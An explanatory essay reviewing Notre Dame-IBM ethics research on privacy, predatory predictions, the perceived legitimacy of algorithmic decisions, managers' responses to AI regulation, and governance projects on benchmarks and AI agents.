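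Martin argues that two definitions of privacy make honeypots seem acceptable. Under the first, privacy is secrecy, so users gave it up when they joined. The second defines privacy as protection from outsiders, which lets the owner use the data however it likes as long as it keeps other companies out. In the navigation example, the app's owner could not sell location data to a broker under this second definition, but could use the same data to sell ads.

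A platform can also use privacy as an excuse to hold back competitors. The speaker maker Sonos asked Amazon for anonymized data on how often Amazon's voice assistant made errors on Sonos devices. Amazon refused, citing customer privacy. Martin, following the legal scholar Rory Van Loo, suspects that Amazon really wanted an advantage for its own speakers.

But she sides with the platform in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2022. The company hiQ collected data from LinkedIn profiles to tell employers which of their workers might be looking for another job. The court was skeptical that users had a privacy interest in the data, while Martin thinks LinkedIn had a legitimate reason to protect it. Both Amazon and LinkedIn cited privacy when they refused to share data. Courts can use contextual integrity to distinguish the cases by asking whether sharing would serve the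 purpose for which people use the platform. Better speakers would help Amazon's customers, but telling employers that a LinkedIn user might leave would probably not help that user's career.

The essay implies that antitrust courts can treat worse privacy terms as an abuse of market power, even if the service is free. Courts should judge those terms in the market where people share their data, such as email, rather than in the advertising market where the company makes its money. Holding a large amount of data does not by itself prove that a company is dominant. Firms should use data only for the service that collected it. A dating site, for example, should not use its members' profiles to offer them mortgages.

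Taken literally, this rule would stop Google from using the content of people's email for advertising, even if no other company ever saw it. Many economists would object that it ignores the benefits of using data. Richard Posner, a judge and leading figure in the economic analysis of law, argued that concealing personal information makes markets less efficient, because employers and others have less information on which to base decisions. Martin answers that this objection applies to secrecy, and that contextual integrity allows useful information to flow.

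That is a good reply to Posner, but advertising also pays for services that people get for free. Martin cites research that found targeted ads promoting more expensive products from lower-quality sellers, so the benefits to consumers may be smaller than they seem. She does not estimate what users would lose if email or search services had less advertising revenue, and a regulator would need to know this before imposing such a strict rule. At a 2026 workshop, the FTC returned to the dispute over how to weigh privacy harms against the benefits of data.

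A cost-benefit analysis can also favor regulation. *Regulating Privacy Policies On Digital Platforms* (Bisceglia, Bonatti and Morton, 2025) models a monopoly platform whose users either take the loss of privacy into account or ignore it. Without regulation, the platform exploits those who ignore it. If the law makes privacy the default, the platform may have to pay people for their data. The model gives regulators a reason to act even if privacy is something to trade, which Martin would not accept.

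### Predictions that make themselves come true

Companies also use data to predict how people will behave. Martin (2023) argues in *Predatory predictions and the ethics of predictive analytics* that a firm can profit from labeling too many people as needing a "penalizing treatment". The treatment may then cause the outcome the firm predicted, which makes the label look correct.

Suppose a lender labels 100 borrowers as high risk and charges them more interest. At the normal rate, 20 of them would have defaulted, but the higher payments raise the number to 40. The lender's records now show 40 correct predictions, though the higher rate caused half of those defaults. The lender has also collected extra interest from people who were never going to default. The borrowers, who have much less power than the lender, bear the cost.

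Martin considers this unethical because it misleads people about the system's accuracy, disregards individual differences and exercises arbitrary power. She wants firms to separate a system's ability to predict from the effects of how they then treat people, to bear more of the cost of penalizing them, and to justify both the predictions and their use. The lender could start by offering the normal rate to a random sample of the borrowers it considers high risk and seeing how many default. A regulator could ask for the results before accepting the lender's claims about accuracy.

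Limiting the flow of data might not prevent this problem. The lender could use only the financial records borrowers expect it to use and still charge many of them too much.

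## Automated decisions, AI regulation and how firms respond

Even if a lender tested its predictions this way and found them accurate, borrowers might still refuse to accept them. Martin and Ari Waldman, a law professor at Northeastern University, studied this kind of reaction in two 2022 articles. They measured perceived legitimacy, the extent to which people judge that a decision is appropriate and deserves acceptance.

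An automated decision can be accurate or legal without being legitimate. A hiring program might predict job performance well partly by using applicants' race, and most people would still reject it. A government may have the legal power to use an algorithm that the public will not accept. The United Kingdom's use of an algorithm to grade students led to protests in 2020.

Public bodies need people to comply voluntarily, so they have a practical interest in legitimacy. Tom Tyler, a psychologist who studies why people obey the law, found that even people who lose out will often accept a decision if they think the process was fair. This helps courts and agencies with fair procedures, but it also suggests that a procedure that seems fair could lead people to accept a bad decision.

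### From potholes to parole

In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, the study of government decisions, Waldman and Martin used a vignette survey like the one on location tracking. They recruited 599 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person rated 30 scenarios about fixing potholes, funding schools, assigning police patrols, providing public health benefits or granting parole. About half read about decisions by a group of people, and the rest read about decisions by a computer program.

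Each scenario specified an error rate between 10 and 50 percent and whether officials had gathered the data for that decision or taken it from people's online browsing. When a program made the decision, the scenario ended with one of three statements about governance: the organization told citizens about the program, hired a professional to oversee the decision, or did neither. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "This decision is legitimate" from −100 to +100.

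| Who made the decision | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Program, with a professional overseeing it | +9 |
| Program, with notice to citizens | −4 |
| Group of people | −9 |
| Program, with neither | −26 |

Across all three forms of governance, the program averaged about −7, slightly better than the human group, so people did not seem to object to computers as such. But its ratings fell as the decision became more important, from +2 for potholes to −13 for parole. Every additional 10 percentage points of error lowered the program's rating by 11 points and the human group's by 15. Waldman and Martin suggest that people have faith in machines to work properly, and warn that this faith may protect algorithms from necessary scrutiny.

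Oversight helped most with the most important decisions, where they had expected it to help least. Compared with notice, it raised ratings by 19 points for parole and 17 for policing, but by only 2 for potholes, an increase that could be due to chance. When a professional oversaw the program, the importance of the decision no longer clearly affected ratings.

Nothing in the scenarios indicated that this professional could overturn a decision or had prevented any errors. Even so, moving from no governance to human oversight raised the rating by about 34 points, roughly as much as cutting the error rate by 30 percentage points. By these estimates, a program that was wrong 40 percent of the time but had human oversight would seem about as legitimate as one that was wrong 10 percent of the time and had no governance.

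The effect may be smaller in practice, because the scenarios stated that agencies provided neither notice nor oversight, and real agencies rarely announce this. The participants were also not a representative sample of Americans, so the differences in ratings between scenarios are more informative than the ratings themselves.

### Appeals and race

ND-TEC funded the companion study, *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022), which examined decisions made by companies. Its nine surveys, with about 4,200 participants in total, covered decisions about which ads or songs to show someone, whether to remove a person's video, whom to hire, and which insurance claims to pay. Some surveys also varied whether the outcome was good for the person and whether the program had partly relied on race or the day of the week.

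The company could use one of five forms of governance: notifying people that a program had made the decision, assessing the program's impact, having an outside firm audit it for bias every year, hiring a professional to oversee it, or letting people appeal to a review board. In a survey that did not mention outcomes, an appeal scored 5 points higher than notice. The other three scored 3 to 7 points lower than notice, which surprised Martin and Waldman.

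Appeals helped most when the outcome was bad. Decisions with bad outcomes averaged −4 in a survey that did not mention governance, and +18 in another survey when the person could appeal. That was still well below the +33 for good outcomes without an appeal. The 22-point gain may overstate the effect because it compares different groups of participants. Among people who all read about both outcomes and governance, decisions with an appeal averaged only 8 points higher than decisions with notice.

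People cared about the reasons for a decision even when it went in the affected person's favor. Scores for good outcomes fell from +33 to −34 when the program had partly used race, far below the −4 for bad outcomes that did not involve race. The option to appeal raised that score only to about −25.

It is unclear why human oversight helped governments but not companies. One possible reason is that every government scenario gave an error rate, so participants may have imagined the professional catching mistakes, while the company scenarios did not mention errors. Oversight also did little for unimportant government decisions, and few people would expect a professional to check a song playlist.

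### Can a procedure make a bad decision look acceptable?

These studies suggest that procedures can make automated decisions more acceptable, to some extent. An appeal did so for bad outcomes and a human overseer for error-prone government programs, but neither study showed that the decisions themselves would improve. Waldman and Martin do not recommend using procedures to gain acceptance. They write that human oversight may be insufficient, and that governments should not consider only popular legitimacy when choosing safeguards.

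Martin and Waldman conclude that policymakers should consider limits on what companies' algorithms may use and do, instead of relying on procedures. Their result on race supports this, because no procedure they tested made it acceptable to use race in decisions. Their evidence against impact assessments is weaker. An assessment that finds a serious flaw could still reassure the public less than an overseer who finds nothing. A regulator would need to know how much each procedure reduces errors, which these surveys did not measure.

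They also criticize the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, for relying on procedure. But its safeguards for automated decisions can include a right to contest the decision, which is similar to the appeal that helped in their own study.

### What managers say they would do

Regulation can also change how companies use AI before any law takes effect. Yong Suk Lee, the ND-TEC affiliate who co-wrote the biometrics response, tested this with Benjamin Larsen, the economist Michael Webb and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the California Supreme Court. Lee was at Stanford and had not yet joined Notre Dame when the team ran its survey in August 2019 and reported the first results in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019). A journal published the final version, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*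 (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022), in April 2022, and ND-TEC added it to its online library.

The 2019 version covers 1,245 US managers in health care, retail and transportation, all at businesses with at least 50 employees. After a short introduction to AI, each manager read one of five texts, chosen at random. They then answered questions about their plans for the following year, and on average expected to use AI in 3.4 business processes.

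| Topic of the text | What managers read | Effect on planned use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | Businesses need to think about AI strategy, transparency, bias, safety and privacy | Comparison group |
| A general AI law | The proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act would make firms disclose their AI systems and report the effects to government | About 16 percent lower |
| Industry regulators | The approach of the agency responsible for the manager's own industry | No clear change |
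| Existing law | Firms could already be liable for negligent use of AI or for decisions about hiring and firing | At least as large a fall as for the general law |
| Data privacy | California's new privacy law would make firms disclose how they use and store personal data | Lower, but only clearly so after adjusting for differences between managers and firms |

All four texts on regulation made managers rate safety as more important. The texts on existing law and data privacy also increased concern about privacy and data security, while the text on industry regulators increased concern about bias and transparency. None of them made managers more concerned about layoffs.

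Managers also divided a hypothetical AI budget among six types of spending. Those who read about the general law gave 3 percentage points more to developing an AI strategy, compared with an average of about 15 percent. They gave less to training employees and to buying AI products from other companies. Reading about regulation, especially existing law and privacy, also led managers to plan to hire more managers. Lee and colleagues describe this as regulation inducing firms to "think".

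The managers who read about existing law learned of no new obligation but still planned to use less AI. Their caution might be good if they had been overlooking laws that already applied to them. A fall in adoption is a loss only if the abandoned uses would have done more good than harm, and the survey did not include a question about which uses managers would give up.

Small firms, with annual revenue under $10 million, accounted for most of the fall in adoption. The 2019 bill would probably have exempted many of them, because it applied to firms with at least $50 million in revenue or personal information on more than a million consumers. If managers react to a headline about a law without checking whether it covers their firm, a government could reduce the fall in adoption by explaining the exemptions clearly.

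The survey results show what managers said they would do, not what they did. Managers took about seven minutes on average to complete the survey, while a real company would have lawyers, competitors and much more time. The four researchers acknowledged this limitation in *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, a July 2022 summary for Brookings, the Washington think tank. They also thought clear rules might encourage some firms to adopt AI by removing legal uncertainty. A survey about proposed rules could easily miss that later benefit.

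### Comments on US rules and the EU AI Act

Lee and Larsen had begun to apply these results to policy in March 2022. Larsen and Lee (2022), in *AI Ethics, Regulation & Firm Implications*, called relying entirely on companies to regulate themselves "a flawed approach", but also expected legislation to be slow. They compared two proposals:

- The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which members of Congress reintroduced in February 2022, would have required large US firms to assess their own automated systems.
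- The EU's AI Act would require companies that provide high-risk AI systems to show that they meet the rules before selling them, and then to monitor how they perform in use.

Larsen and Lee recommended that companies strengthen their internal audits and bring in outside examiners before any law required it. They thought this would give managers more information and reduce their uncertainty about liability. The companion study, published a month earlier, found that audits did little to raise perceived legitimacy. Both can be right, because an audit can be useful to managers even if customers give the company no credit for it.

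In the Brookings article, Lee and the other three researchers argued that early regulation might slow adoption but make AI safer and less biased. They also warned that broad laws like the Algorithmic Accountability Act could make it harder to account for differences between industries. Their experiment supports this warning only weakly. Transportation managers in the industry group read that their regulator wanted to remove barriers to self-driving vehicles, so they were hardly reacting to a new restriction. In retail, each of the four texts reduced planned adoption by 23 to 28 percent, including the one about the industry's own regulator. A better reason for separate rules is that a self-driving car and an online ad can cause very different kinds of harm.

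Lee, Martin and their co-authors published these comments as scholars, not on behalf of ND-TEC. Larsen and Lee expected the EU AI Act to take effect in 2023, but the EU did not adopt it until 2024. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, a gap that the legal scholar Nicoletta Rangone discussed in The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union’s AI Regulation* (2026).

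### The Lab's later work on governance

The Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab completed its more recent governance projects after moving from ND-TEC to ECG. One of them, Benchmark Cards, deals with benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that companies and auditors use to evaluate and compare AI models. Nuno Moniz of Notre Dame worked with Michael Hind and Elizabeth Daly of IBM on a standard format for recording a benchmark's properties, and they created a public database. The Lab funded the project as one of eleven that ran from 2024 to December 2025.

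Suppose two companies each tell a hospital that their model scored 95 percent on a test for bias. One might measure gender stereotypes in English, and the other racial differences in medical advice. If both tests had a standard record, the hospital could see that the scores are not comparable. But it could not tell from the records alone whether either test predicts how a model will treat the hospital's patients.

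Another project addressed the Federal Aviation Administration's proposed rules for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. In January 2025 the Lab funded researchers at Brown University and Notre Dame to study the use of AI-enabled drones in emergencies. They published their findings, along with white papers, through the *MIT Science Policy Review*, hoping to influence how governments regulate such systems. The Lab's annual report lists this as an achievement but doesn't identify any resulting change to the proposed rules.

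The Lab's 2026 grants fund research on AI agents, which carry out tasks and make decisions with little supervision. Heng Xu, Cam Kormylo and Nan Zhang of Notre Dame argue that an agent should generate options for workers rather than make choices for them. They worry that an algorithm can pass a formal fairness test and still disadvantage a qualified person. They also expect "anticipatory conformity", in which workers change their behavior to match what they think the AI rewards. For example, a salesperson might make many short calls because they believe the system counts calls.

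This project is at a much earlier stage than the other two. The Lab chose it as one of five projects to receive up to $20,000 for four months of research design. The teams could then apply for up to $100,000 to carry out the research. Lee is co-leading another of the five, on how AI changes the tasks that make up a job and how this affects workers' skills and autonomy.

Offering options may be hard to separate from choosing. If an agent reads 500 job applications and shows a manager three, the manager makes the final choice, but the agent has already rejected 497 people. A useful rule would have to cover how the agent draws up the shortlist and whether the manager can consider other applicants. Otherwise, an employer could call the manager's choice human oversight, which may reassure people even if it corrects none of the agent's mistakes.
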